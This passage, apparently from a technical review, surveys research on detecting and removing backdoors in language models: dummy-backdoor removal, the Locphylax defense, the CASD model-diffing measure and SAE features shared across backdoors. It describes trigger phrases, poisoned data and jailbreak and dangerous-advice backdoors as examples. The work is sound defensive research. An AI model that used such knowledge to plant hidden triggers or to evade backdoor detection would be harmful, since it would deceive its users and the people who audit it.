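The other control addresses that possibility better. The researchers used an optimized suffix, of the kind Ball and colleagues studied, to make the model comply without either backdoor. They selected 16 requests for which the suffix and both triggers produced answers with similarities of at least 0.85, and compared the activation changes that each of the three caused. The changes from the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the change from the suffix, especially in the middle and later layers.

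So complying with a similar answer is not enough to produce the highest cosines. The two word backdoors shared something that the suffix lacked. This could be a mechanism that backdoor training creates, or the way the model represents a single odd word, since both triggers were odd words and the suffix was not. The control would be more informative with a word trigger and a style trigger, because their cosines of 0.6 to 0.8 leave less room for a gap above the suffix's. If that gap disappeared, different types of backdoor would be no more similar to each other than to an ordinary jailbreak.

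### A dummy with a different target behavior

Iwahana and colleagues also gave the dummy and the attacker's backdoor different target behaviors. The dummy, "BadMagic", made the model begin answers to harmless questions with "You are stupid", while the attacker's random string made it comply with harmful requests. The researchers planted both in one training run and then removed the dummy.

| Model | Dummy, before and after removal | Jailbreak backdoor, before and after removal |
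|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% → 1% | 80% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.5% → 2% | 83% → 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% → 0.5% | 83% → 84% |

The procedure removed the dummy backdoor in every model but did not reliably remove the jailbreak backdoor. The researchers describe the effect on the jailbreak backdoor as slight and conclude that backdoors with different tasks may have little in common. The effect was slight in Mistral, but in Qwen the jailbreak backdoor's success rate fell by about two-fifths. Qwen's helpfulness score also fell, from 5.26 to 4.26, so the backdoor's decline may partly reflect general damage to the model.

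In the failed Llama and Mistral experiments, both triggers were odd words inserted into the prompt. If removal had taught the models to ignore odd words, it would also have disabled the jailbreak backdoor. In the same-behavior experiments, removal must therefore have affected something closer to the target behavior than trigger recognition is.

But changing the target behavior also changed the removal data. The data for a jailbreak dummy pair harmful requests with refusals, while the data for the insult dummy pair harmless questions with normal answers, so removing the insult dummy gave the model no practice in refusing. In Mistral, the success rate of harmful requests without a trigger even rose from 5 to 15 percent after the removal. The jailbreak backdoor may therefore have survived because the retraining didn't restore refusal, rather than because the two backdoors shared no mechanism.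 One pair of behaviors is too few to settle the question. Bouger and colleagues tested a wider range by removing backdoors with eight different effects.

### Backdoors that merge in the last layer

Locphylax, a similar defense introduced in *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025), produced different evidence about where backdoors converge. It also plants known backdoors in a suspect model and then trains them away, but the planted backdoors don't need to produce the attacker's target behavior.

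In the main example, the attacker had trained Qwen2.5-7B to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and to begin its answer with "Aha" when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". Lin and colleagues planted two triggers of their own, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", which made the model reply "What can I say". They then plotted the activations at the last token with t-SNE, a technique for showing high-dimensional points in two dimensions while keeping close neighbors together where possible.

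At layer 17, the triggers formed complicated patterns with no common region. In the final layer, the attacker's trigger and the planted ones clustered together, away from ordinary prompts. Iwahana and colleagues found high similarity from the middle layers onward, but their backdoors shared a target behavior and a training run. The methods also differ. A t-SNE plot emphasizes local differences, so it can separate points that have a large shared component. The plots therefore don't rule out a common direction in the middle layers.

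Lin and colleagues attribute the clustering to what they call answer overwriting. After the planting, the attacker's trigger makes the model write "What can I say" instead of "Aha", as the planted triggers do. The clustering in the final layer is therefore mainly a sign that the answers have become the same.

Overwriting happened without special encouragement, but not for every prompt. To make it more complete, the researchers added a term to the training loss that pulls the two planted triggers together in the final layer. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average final-layer activations for the two triggers, the term is

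L_cluster = average distance² of each trigger's activations from its own μ + average distance² from the other trigger's μ

The full loss is then

L = L_planting + α · L_cluster

where α brings the two terms to the same order of magnitude. The attacker's trigger does not appear in L_cluster, because the defender has no examples of it. The term creates one large region for the planted backdoors, and the attacker's trigger tends to fall into it.

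In the last stage, the defender trains the model to respond normally to prompts containing the planted triggers. Attack success, averaged over three kinds of attacker trigger (a word, a phrase and a long passage), fell from at least 95 percent to 5.9 percent in Mistral, 2.9 percent in Llama and 4.4 percent in Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples left it at 41, 90 and 90 percent respectively. Accuracy on the film reviews hardly changed.

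The method also worked on jailbreak backdoors that other researchers had inserted through poisoned human feedback. After the known backdoor was planted, the model answered a harmful request containing the attacker's trigger with "What can I say?", and after the final stage it refused.

### Convergence that the defense creates

Lin and colleagues also tested which layers each backdoor depends on by forcing one attention head at a time to pay equal attention to all earlier tokens, so that it could no longer pick out the trigger. The table shows how much this reduced the success of the attacker's trigger, averaged over the heads in each layer, in one of the models with poisoned feedback.

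| Layer | Fall in success before planting | Fall in success after planting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 22% |
| 11 | 97% | 20% |
| 4 | 28% | 93% |
| 6 | 22% | 85% |
| 7 | 19% | 96% |

Before the planting, the original backdoor depended mainly on layers 5 and 11. Afterwards it depended on layers 4, 6 and 7. In the Qwen model, its critical layer moved from layer 18 to layer 4, which was also the critical layer for the planted triggers.

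These effects are surprisingly large for single heads, given how little each early head contributed in Gaperon. Forcing a head to attend evenly may therefore disturb the model in other ways, but general disturbance would not easily explain why the sensitive layers changed.

The change suggests that the planting created most of the convergence. Before it, the attacker's trigger had its own route through the model, and afterward it used the same route as the new backdoors. This shift is less surprising given that "BadMagic" also set off a backdoor planted with a different word. A model that learns to respond to two strange phrases may well respond to a third, especially if the new training data contain no examples that teach it to treat the third phrase differently.

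That may also explain why Locphylax could remove backdoors with a different target behavior while the insult dummy could not. In the insult experiment, the model learned both backdoors in the same run, from examples that clearly distinguished them. Locphylax plants its backdoors later, using training data that doesn't show what the attacker's trigger does. One could test this by planting the insult dummy after the jailbreak backdoor instead of alongside it.

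In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) explicitly aim to make different triggers converge during training. They add defensive triggers to the training data to merge them with the attacker's triggers into a single representation, then break that representation with further training. A defender who can retrain the model therefore doesn't need the triggers to share a mechanism beforehand.

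A detector needs different backdoors to share a mechanism even without a planted dummy, because it has to examine a model as the attacker left it. The dummy backdoor experiments only partly settle whether they do. Iwahana and colleagues measured their cosines in models that had learned both backdoors together, so the joint training could have aligned them. When the defense was applied to finished models, the attacker's backdoor existed first, but planting the dummy may have changed it. In one Mistral model with the insult behavior, planting the dummy reduced the success rate of the attacker's syntax trigger from 96 to 32 percent before any attempt at removal.

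The best signs that triggers already shared a mechanism come from cases where planting had little effect or did not occur. "BadMagic" already worked in the word-backdoored models, the Biblical style served as a dummy without becoming more effective, and BEEAR needed no planted trigger. All of these cases involve backdoors that unlock harmful requests, and except for the effect of "BadMagic", they could reflect only a shared dependence on refusal. A cleaner test would record how the attacker's trigger changes activations before planting and compare this with the change the dummy causes afterwards. If the two changes were already aligned, a detector built on the dummy could have recognized the attacker's trigger in the original model.

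## Removing one of eight backdoors and watching the others

The insult dummy experiment tested whether removal carries over between two target behaviors. In June 2026, Bouger and colleagues published a wider test in which they planted eight backdoors in the same model, trained away one at a time, and measured how well the other seven still worked. None of the eight has to overcome refusal, so a general increase in caution could not explain why a backdoor stopped working.

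### Eight triggers and four kinds of behavior

Each trigger is a fixed sequence of three rare or untranslatable words from various languages. The backdoors form four pairs:

| Pair | What the model does after the trigger | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Continues in French or German | A language-identification program labels the output as French or German |
| Sentiment | Continues in a clearly positive or negative tone | A sentiment classifier gives the matching label |
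| Fixed sentence | Writes "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE" | The exact sentence appears |
| Letter case | Continues entirely in capitals or in lowercase | Every letter has the right case |

To make a poisoned example, the researchers cut an educational web text after 25 to 50 words, inserted a trigger, and added a continuation that showed the target behavior. For the letter-case examples, the continuation was the rest of the original text in capitals or lowercase. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote the positive and negative continuations. The French and German ones came from Gaperon's poisoned texts, with new trigger words replacing the Latin ones.

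The team planted backdoors in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B, and the 1B and 8B versions of Gaperon. The Gaperon models already had the two language backdoors, so they received only the other six. Each backdoor made up 1 percent of the planting data. Planting took 50 training steps, each with 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens. The total was about 210 million tokens, far fewer than the trillions used in a model's original training.

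Each removal run then trained the model for 20 steps on texts that contain one of the triggers but continue normally, so the model learns to ignore that trigger. A control run continued training on text without triggers. The success rates of all the backdoors stayed the same in this run, so continued training alone did not make the models forget their backdoors.

Removing a backdoor also did little harm to general ability. With all eight backdoors in place, Llama-3.1-8B answered 62.6 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. After each of the eight removals, it scored between 62.1 and 62.7 percent.

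### Which backdoors disappeared together

The results are clearest for Llama-3.1-8B, the only one of the six models that learned all eight backdoors well. The smaller models in particular learned the letter-case pair poorly. In Llama-3.1-8B, removal had these effects on the French backdoor and the two fixed-sentence backdoors:

| Backdoor removed | French backdoor | Fixed-sentence backdoors |
|---|---|---|
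| German | Suppressed | Still worked nearly every time |
| Capitals or lowercase | Suppressed | Still worked nearly every time |
| Positive or negative sentiment | Much weaker effect | Still worked nearly every time |
| "MY NAME IS BOB" | Almost unchanged | The two sentences affected each other unequally |
| None (clean text) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Most of these effects were mutual. Removing a language backdoor weakened the letter-case backdoors, and removing a letter-case backdoor weakened the language ones. The link between French and capital letters is more surprising than the one between German and French, which are the same kind of behavior and share attention heads in Gaperon. French and capital letters both change the form of the text without changing its subject, but this does not seem to fully explain their link, because a change of tone does the same and the sentiment backdoors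 had much less effect on French.

The fixed sentences were the exception. Their average success rate stayed near 100 percent when backdoors outside their own pair were removed, although removing the fixed sentences weakened some of the other backdoors. In both Gaperon models, the success rate of "MY NAME IS BOB" did not change during any of the other removals. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than the other behaviors do. Removing it would then disturb components that other backdoors need, while removing the others would leave enough of its mechanism intact for it to keep working.

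Removing other backdoors did less to stop fixed output than to stop the other three kinds of behavior. This is a problem for defenders, because an attacker may well want fixed output, such as a particular web address or a line of code.

Strict scoring may make the letter-case backdoors look easier to suppress than they are. The LessWrong post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* criticizes tests that look for one exact output. Such a test counts a model that has learned to say "I am sorry" after the trigger as cured if it says "We are sorry" instead. In the experiments by Bouger and colleagues, an all-capitals backdoor would likewise count as having failed if the continuation contained a single lowercase letter. Strict scoring can't explain why the fixed sentences survived, since the test for them was equally strict.

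### Comparing two removals

Bouger and colleagues suspected that removing one backdoor suppresses another when the two removals change the model in similar ways. To test this, they introduced a model-diffing measure called the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD).

The first step is to find out how much a removal changed each component of the model. For a component c and a removed backdoor b, the shift is

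s_b(c) = average distance between c's activation before and after removing b

The main version uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. A removal's shift profile is the set of shifts for all components. The profiles are comparable because every removal starts from the same model with eight backdoors.

The second step compares two profiles. If b is the backdoor of interest and b′ is the one that the researchers actually removed, then

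CASD = sum over components of |s_b′(c) − s_b(c)|

Suppose a model has three components. Removing the French backdoor directly shifts them by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, while removing the German one shifts them by 0.25, 0.4 and 0.1. The absolute differences are 0.05, 0.1 and 0, so the CASD is their sum, 0.15. Before the German removal begins, all the German shifts are zero and the CASD is 0.8, the sum of the French shifts. The real sums have many more terms and reach values in the hundreds.

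The researchers computed the distance at successive steps of each removal run and compared it with the attack success rate of the backdoor of interest. In Llama-3.1-8B, every run started far from the French reference, when the French backdoor still worked almost every time. The runs that suppressed it, such as the German and lowercase removals, ended at distances below 300, while the runs that failed to suppress it stayed further away.

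They summarized the relationship with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the points have the same order by distance as by remaining success. The main correlations are between 0.875 and 0.945 for the Llama and Qwen models and lower for Gaperon. The table also gives the average of the correlations for the individual backdoors, and the main correlation recalculated using Euclidean (straight-line) distance instead of cosine distance for the shifts.

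| Model | Headline correlation | Average over individual backdoors | Headline correlation with Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.875 | 0.66 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.929 | 0.92 | 0.922 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.945 | 0.73 | 0.923 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.904 | 0.89 | 0.725 |
| Gaperon-1B | 0.695 | 0.69 | 0.694 |
| Gaperon-8B | 0.721 | 0.69 | 0.640 |

For every model except Llama-3.1-8B, the main reported correlation pools the points from all the backdoors. Pooling can raise a correlation, because a hard-to-remove backdoor such as "MY NAME IS BOB" adds a cluster of points with both high distance and high success. In the two smallest Llama and Qwen models, the correlations for individual backdoors are noticeably lower on average, partly because distance barely predicted the success of the poorly learned lowercase backdoor. In the two larger models, the relationship is strong, at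 least with cosine distance.

### A sudden drop

As a removal run proceeded, the distance to the reference fell for a while with little effect on the other backdoor. When the distance reached a critical value, that backdoor's success rate dropped sharply. Bouger and colleagues interpret this as a threshold for how close a removal has to bring the model to the reference before the other backdoor fails. Removals aimed at other backdoors never brought the model close enough to the reference for "MY NAME IS BOB".

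Part of this pattern may come from the scoring. The researchers generated 25 tokens per prompt, always taking the model's most likely next token. Suppose French words lead English ones by a wide margin after the trigger, and each step of the removal narrows that margin a little. The output would stay French until the margin reached zero and then switch to English, so the success rate would drop suddenly even though the underlying signal had shrunk gradually. A continuous score, like the difference between French and English word scores that Kulumba and colleagues used, would show whether the signal itself drops suddenly.

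The threshold does help with the direction of cause and effect. The distance falls before the success rate does, which suggests that some of the internal change comes before the backdoor fails. The failure itself also makes the model's activations on triggered text resemble the reference, because once the French trigger stops working, the model treats that text as ordinary English, as it does after a direct removal. But this alone would not lower the distance before the success rate fell.

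### Size without direction

The main weakness of CASD as evidence for a shared mechanism is that it compares how much each component moved but ignores the direction. Suppose a component's activation starts at (1, 0), and one removal moves it to (0.8, 0.6) while another moves it to (0.8, −0.6). Both new vectors have a cosine of 0.8 with the original, so both shifts are 0.2 and the component adds nothing to the CASD. But the two changes, (−0.2, 0.6) and (−0.2, −0.6), are nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.8.

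A small CASD therefore means that two removals disturbed the same components by similar amounts. This could happen because both backdoors use those components in the same way, or because some components are easier to change and training changes them first, regardless of the trigger. Bouger and colleagues call the measure a proxy and note that similar profiles do not guarantee similar activations.

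The correlations also mix comparisons within runs with comparisons between runs. Within a run, distance and success both tend to fall as training proceeds, and successive steps are not independent evidence. Comparing different runs is more useful, but there are only seven for each backdoor. A good baseline would be the total size of each removal's shift, measured without a reference profile. If that predicted the remaining success rate equally well, similarity to the reference would add nothing to the explanation.

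A backdoor's direction can be measured. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) estimates it from 100 prompts with and without the trigger, then changes the model's activations along that direction to test whether it has a causal effect. The paper also addresses a confound that would affect the eight backdoors. When a trigger makes a model refuse, the average difference between triggered and ordinary runs mostly captures the refusal. In a Qwen model, the overlap between the backdoor direction and the refusal directions was 0.73. To correct for this, the method generates one answer to the ordinary prompt and measures the activations over that answer twice, once after the ordinary prompt and once after the triggered one. Because the answer's words are identical both times, the remaining difference comes from the trigger.

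Applying this method to Llama-3.1-8B would give a French direction and a capital-letters direction that reflect more than French words and capital letters. If the two directions were similar and subtracting one weakened both backdoors, that would be much stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than CASD can provide.

### Backdoors planted at different times

The Llama and Qwen models learned all eight backdoors in the same 50 training steps, so joint training might again explain any sharing. The Gaperon models provide a partial check because they learned their language backdoors during pretraining and the other six later.

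In Gaperon-8B, removing either language backdoor disabled the other and weakened the lowercase backdoor. Removing the lowercase backdoor weakened both language backdoors. So removing one backdoor can weaken another that the model learned at a different stage of training and from a different batch of data. The critical distance was higher for the language backdoors than for those planted later, and the correlation between distance and success was lower than in the Llama and Qwen models.

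This answers the objection that joint training is necessary for transfer. But the second round of planting may have moved the language backdoors to different layers, as planting moved the attacker's backdoor in the Locphylax experiments. Measuring the language backdoors' circuits before and after the second planting would show whether they moved.

### Learning to ignore three odd words

Bouger and colleagues' first caveat is that all eight triggers have the same form, which they chose so that differences in form could not affect the comparison. A removal run may therefore teach the model to carry on as before whenever three strange words appear in the middle of a text. This would weaken other backdoors even if each one had a separate mechanism from recognition to output.

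Two further experiments on Llama-3.1-8B fit both this explanation and a shared mechanism. Including the trigger in a larger share of the removal examples suppressed the other backdoors more, with the effect rising quickly at first. A higher learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights more, also increased this suppression. Stronger training against one phrase would be expected to spread to similar phrases, but it would also do more damage to any mechanism the backdoors share. The results also mean that a backdoor that survived 20 steps might not survive a harsher removal.

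The pattern of transfer is harder to explain by the form of the triggers alone. If the model had learned to ignore any three odd words, all seven remaining backdoors should have failed, including the fixed sentences. Removing "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French backdoor almost unchanged, which is evidence against a second explanation, that the model learned to ignore the triggers only partially and the fixed sentences survived because a weak trigger signal is enough to produce them. If that were so, removing "MY NAME IS BOB" would have required weakening the signal the most, and should have disabled nearly every other backdoor.

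The target behavior therefore seems to matter, but the choice of trigger words could also explain the result. Each behavior had its own three words, and those for French, German and lowercase may happen to resemble one another more than they resemble those for Bob. Reassigning the same phrases to different behaviors and repeating the removals would test this.

The researchers varied the form of the trigger once, replacing the three trigger words for positive sentiment with a row of ten owl emojis and leaving the French trigger unchanged. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the owl backdoor, but removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. This is some evidence that transfer can occur between triggers as different as emojis and rare words. But both are strange insertions in ordinary text, and the model might have learned to ignore such insertions in general.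 The researchers also acknowledge that the pair was a poor choice, since French and positive sentiment affected each other only weakly to begin with. French and letter case would have been a better pair.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The simplest missing test is a control run that inserts three rare words that were never triggers into ordinary text and trains the model for the same 20 steps to continue normally. The existing control contained no triggers, so it did not test the effect of training a model to ignore odd words. If the new control suppressed the French backdoor as much as removing the German one did, the form of the trigger would be enough to explain the result. However, the model already ignores these words, so the training might change very little, and a null result would be hard to interpret.

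A stronger design would vary form and behavior separately within one model. Three backdoors would be enough to start with:

1. Three rare words make the model continue in French.
2. An archaic writing style makes it continue in French.
3. Three other rare words make it continue in capitals.

The experimenter would remove the first backdoor and test the other two. If the model had learned to ignore odd words, the capitals backdoor would fail and the archaic style would still produce French. If the removal had disabled a mechanism specific to switching into French, the archaic style would stop producing French and the capitals backdoor would still work. If both failed, the removal might have disabled a more general mechanism for changing the form of the text. Removing the style backdoor first instead would show whether the two word-triggered backdoors also failed.

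It would be best to measure as soon as the first trigger stops working, because continued training increases transfer. The experimenter should also confirm that the repaired model can still translate into French on request.

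## Internal features shared by backdoors with different effects

Bouger and colleagues planted most of their backdoors together and gave them all the same kind of trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each backdoor and varied both the triggers and the effects. They concluded that many backdoors pass through a shared bottleneck in the model's activations. This is the broadest claim of a common mechanism so far, but their measurements support only part of it.

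### Finding features that recur

The study covers six behaviors:

| Behavior | Example of a trigger | What the trigger does |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | "Current year: 2024" | The model answers harmful requests |
| Refusal | Two markers inserted in the prompt | The model refuses harmless requests, such as a translation |
| Watching | "BadMagic" | The model replies "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" |
| Password lock | The correct password | The model answers normally, which it otherwise declines to do |
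| Country | "Country: Singapore" | The model gives dangerous advice, for example about a poisoned child |
| Sentiment | "Discussing OpenAI:" | The model gives a review the wrong label |

The researchers planted all six backdoors in three Qwen3 models (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters), two Gemma 3 models (4 and 12 billion) and Llama-3.1-8B using LoRA fine-tuning. In Qwen3-8B, they also planted a sentiment backdoor with BadEdit, a method that writes the link between trigger and target behavior directly into the weights.

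To find the features involved in a backdoor b, they ran 100 triggered prompts through both the clean model and the backdoored one. They used the same sparse autoencoder to split both sets of activations into features, then calculated how much each feature i had shifted:

Δᵢ(b) = average over triggered prompts of [zᵢ(backdoored model) − zᵢ(clean model)]

Here zᵢ is the feature's activation. For each of three source behaviors (jailbreak, password lock and watching), the researchers listed the ten features with the largest shifts in either direction. They called a feature shared if it was on at least two of the three lists. Five features in Qwen3-8B qualified: F3459, F25828, F33881, F40485 and F59906. This selection did not use the other four backdoors, so the researchers could use them as a test.

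Five shared features are far more than chance would produce. The autoencoder has about 65,000 features, so three random lists of ten would have a feature in common only about once in 200 attempts. But some of the overlap could come from shared data, because the password-lock and watching models were trained on the same collection of general instructions, and the prompts for both lists came from the same set of school mathematics problems.

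### Separating the trigger from the training

The shift Δ compares two models on triggered prompts only, so it includes changes that fine-tuning made whether or not the trigger is present. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, separate the two by running a clean and a poisoned model on prompts with and without the trigger. Two features from a Gemma model with a backdoor in news classification show the difference:

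| Feature | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f117312 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| f837 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

The formula for Δ subtracts the second number from the fourth, which gives 13.7 for f117312 and 7.0 for f837. Both are large shifts, but only f117312 responds to the trigger. Training raised f837 by 6.7 even on ordinary prompts. In general,

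Δ = (change from training without the trigger) + (extra change when the trigger is present)

A feature can therefore rank highly for several backdoors just because fine-tuning tends to move it.

Harmless fine-tuning also changes activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking cakes. The change in activations was visible even on the first few words of unrelated web text. An AI agent that could inspect this change identified the broad subject of the training for 91 percent of the models. Fine-tuning on a wide range of conversations left almost no such trace.

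A general rise in compliance might explain why backdoors with different subjects share features, whereas traces that reflect the subject of the training would not. *DataShield* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data raised a compliance score in the models' activations on harmful prompts, although the models still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a similar observation in one model, where harmless fine-tuning shifted a compliance direction more than a harmfulness direction.

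Mahmoud and colleagues did not include a control model, a Qwen3-8B fine-tuned the same way on the same instructions but without a trigger. If the same five features topped that model's list, they would be signs of fine-tuning rather than of backdoors. Without this control, the evidence that the features matter to backdoors comes from steering.

### Suppressing and amplifying the features

The researchers steered the backdoored models with one feature at a time. They subtracted the feature's direction on triggered prompts to suppress it, and measured how far the attack success rate fell. They added the direction on clean prompts to amplify the feature, and counted how many of those prompts produced the target behavior. Each cell below gives the reduction from suppression, then the success rate from amplification, both in percent.

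| Feature | Jailbreak (source) | Watching (source) | Password lock (source) | Refusal | Country | Sentiment (LoRA) | Sentiment (BadEdit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3459 | 98 / 58 | 100 / 1 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 1 | 14 / 78 | 0 / 89 | 22 / 10 |
| F25828 | 89 / 2 | 97 / 98 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 39 | 81 / 0 | 0 / 71 | 5 / 13 |
| F33881 | 98 / 44 | 8 / 1 | 0 / 94 | 44 / 11 | 79 / 13 | 96 / 76 | 42 / 30 |
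| F40485 | 16 / 68 | 3 / 36 | 0 / 100 | 68 / 5 | 8 / 14 | 4 / 91 | 7 / 26 |
| F59906 | 56 / 72 | 100 / 47 | 0 / 83 | 30 / 3 | 65 / 29 | 0 / 65 | 3 / 11 |

Suppression tests whether a feature is necessary for a behavior, and amplification tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behavior without the trigger. A feature can meet one condition without the other. Suppressing F25828 cut the jailbreak backdoor's success by 89 percent, but amplifying it made the model comply with only 2 percent of harmful requests, so the backdoor seems to need this feature along with something else. F3459 showed the reverse pattern in the LoRA sentiment backdoor. Amplifying it made the model give 89 percent of clean reviews the attacker's label, but suppressing it did not weaken the trigger, so the trigger can evidently produce that label without F3459.

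Subtraction is an imperfect test of whether a feature is necessary, because it can do more than remove the feature. If a feature contributes 3 units along its direction and the experimenter subtracts 10, the result is −7, which may be a value that no clean or triggered prompt produces. The behavior might then stop because the activation was pushed in the opposite direction, not because the original 3 units are missing. Setting the feature to zero, as in *LLM Forensics*, avoids this problem.

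### Overlap without a single bottleneck

No feature controls every backdoor. F25828 had the broadest effect, but suppressing it more than halved the success of only four of the seven backdoors. Doing so eliminated the refusal behavior but had no effect on the LoRA sentiment backdoor. Suppressing F33881 cut the LoRA sentiment backdoor by 96 percent and refusal by 44 percent.

"Shared" therefore means that the backdoors depend on overlapping sets of features. This is a weaker finding than a single bottleneck, where blocking one point would stop them all. The overlap is still considerable, since suppressing either F25828 or F33881 cut success by at least 79 percent for five of the six LoRA backdoors. The autoencoder may also have split one broad mechanism into several features. Suppressing all five features at once would test this, but the researchers steered with one at a time.

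The two sentiment backdoors have the same task, but the researchers planted one through LoRA training and the other by editing the model. F33881 was the most effective feature against both, but it reduced the edited backdoor by only 42 percent, compared with 96 percent for the LoRA one. Amplifying the five features flipped between 65 and 91 percent of clean reviews in the LoRA model, but only 10 to 30 percent in the edited one. F33881 also reduced the country backdoor more than it reduced the edited sentiment backdoor. So the planting method seems to matter at least as much as the target behavior, and part of what the LoRA backdoors share may come from LoRA training itself. But the comparison includes only one edited backdoor in one model.

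The way an attacker poisons the data also affects which features a backdoor uses. A dirty-label attack adds the trigger to examples and gives them the wrong label, while a clean-label attack adds it only to examples that already have the desired label, so no label looks wrong. Zeng, Niu and colleagues compared 27 backdoors of each kind. Among the features that contributed most to the dirty-label backdoors, the most common type was always one like f117312, which was nearly inactive until the poisoned model processed the trigger. In the clean-label backdoors, the most common type was always one that was already active on ordinary prompts and that the trigger changed less sharply.

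This difference affected defenses. In Llama, BEEAR reduced the success rate of the dirty-label backdoors to about 17 percent on average, but left the clean-label ones at around 90 percent. A detector built using dirty-label backdoors might therefore rely on a sharp signal that clean-label backdoors don't have.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a backdoor that the five shared features did not reliably control. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples that linked the year 2027 to Israeli food and the years 2024 to 2026 to dishes from other countries. When a prompt gave a date in 2027, the trained model favored Israel even in answers to unrelated questions. The shared features were not strongly active on these prompts. Only two other features reliably controlled the bias, and both responded narrowly to Hebrew text and content about Israel.

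### The password lock

The password lock differs from a typical backdoor because its trigger restores good behavior. Four of the five features unlocked the model when amplified, producing normal answers on 83 to 100 percent of prompts without the password. Suppressing the features on prompts with the password never locked the model again.

Mahmoud and colleagues first suggest that the features control whether the model complies, and later that they act as a general switch into whatever mode the attacker specified. The first idea is hard to reconcile with the refusal backdoor, because suppressing F25828 made the jailbreak model comply less but made the refusal model comply more. The second idea fits both results, but it implies that suppressing the switch should lock the password model again, which did not happen with any of the five features.

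Alternatively, steering may often just disrupt what fine-tuning added and return the model to its earlier behavior. A clean Qwen3-8B answers ordinary questions, so any strong steering might undo the lock. This would also explain many of the successful suppressions, but not the cases where amplification made a model produce the attacker's behavior on clean prompts.

### Random features as a control

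The study did not repeat the steering with random features, which is one way to tell disruption from a specific effect. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, found that this control can change the conclusion. They fine-tuned three models on invented medical notes, then steered against SAE features to make the models less likely to reveal names, ID numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. This appeared to work in 17 of 36 combinations of model, layer and type of data. Only one of the 17 passed when they added a second measure of leakage and required the steering to have at least five times the effect of a random direction of the same size.

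In three of their nine combinations of model and layer, the procedure chose the same feature for all four types of data, but none of these choices passed the test, so choosing the same feature repeatedly is not enough to establish a common cause. In one Llama layer, the chosen feature was about equally active on all four types, yet steering with it affected names 2.3 times as much as the others. For names, it had a larger effect than random directions from the whole space, but a smaller effect than 14 of 20 directions from the same autoencoder.

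Random features would be an especially useful control for the refusal backdoor. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that steering with a random feature brought refusal rates close to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. Intervening on F25828 may have eliminated the refusal backdoor in the same indiscriminate way. But suppressing F3459 did not affect that backdoor, so not every intervention at the strengths used was enough to eliminate it.

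The watching backdoor is better evidence of a specific effect than the sentiment backdoors are. Amplifying F25828 produced the watching backdoor's fixed response on 98 percent of clean prompts, and general disruption is unlikely to make a model write one particular sentence. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of features linked to a model's personas, found that 69 to 85 percent of random directions had no consistent effect, compared with 21 to 26 percent of selected features. General disruption could more easily reproduce the effect of the sentiment backdoors, because a review has only two possible labels and any bias toward one of them may count as success.

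### Directions from a single backdoor

Mahmoud and colleagues also tried two directions that don't require an autoencoder. One was the mean-difference direction between triggered and clean prompts for a single backdoor. The other was a version of the defection probe that had detected Anthropic's sleeper agents, rebuilt from 50 yes-or-no questions such as "Are you waiting for a trigger?" They derived each direction from one backdoored model and used it unchanged on the others. They report no results for either direction on the password lock.

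| Backdoor | Suppression, mean difference | Suppression, defection probe | Amplification, mean difference | Amplification, defection probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 79.8 | 44.0 | 89.9 | 41.0 |
| Country | 39.4 | 38.4 | 67.7 | 99.0 |
| Watching | 62.0 | 15.0 | 99.0 | 51.0 |
| Refusal | 77.0 | 4.0 | 26.0 | 46.0 |
| Sentiment (LoRA) | 0.0 | 3.8 | 61.0 | 100.0 |
| Sentiment (BadEdit) | 1.9 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |

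Amplifying the defection probe's direction often produced a target behavior, but suppressing it seldom stopped one. In both sentiment models, amplifying it caused every clean review to receive the attacker's label, while suppressing it had almost no effect when the trigger was present. The mean-difference direction had a substantial effect on the jailbreak, refusal and watching backdoors both when amplified and when suppressed, except when amplified for refusal.

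The researchers argue that SAE features give more precise control than either direction. Much of that advantage comes from having five features to choose from. Choosing the best feature for each of the six backdoors in this table reduced success by an average of 86 percent, compared with 43 percent for the mean-difference direction. But a defender facing an unknown backdoor would have to choose one feature in advance. The average reduction would be about 62 percent with F25828 and 61 percent with F33881, but F59906 and F3459 would do slightly worse than the mean-difference direction, at about 42 and 39 percent, and F40485 would average only about 18 percent.

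### Removing the features during training

The researchers did remove the shared features together in a different experiment, using concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), a method that Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. At every step of fine-tuning, CAFT deletes the part of the activation that lies in the space spanned by the chosen directions:

h′ = h − Ph

P is the projection onto that space. Training can't use those directions to reduce the loss, so a backdoor that depends on them should fail to form. After training, the model runs without the deletion.

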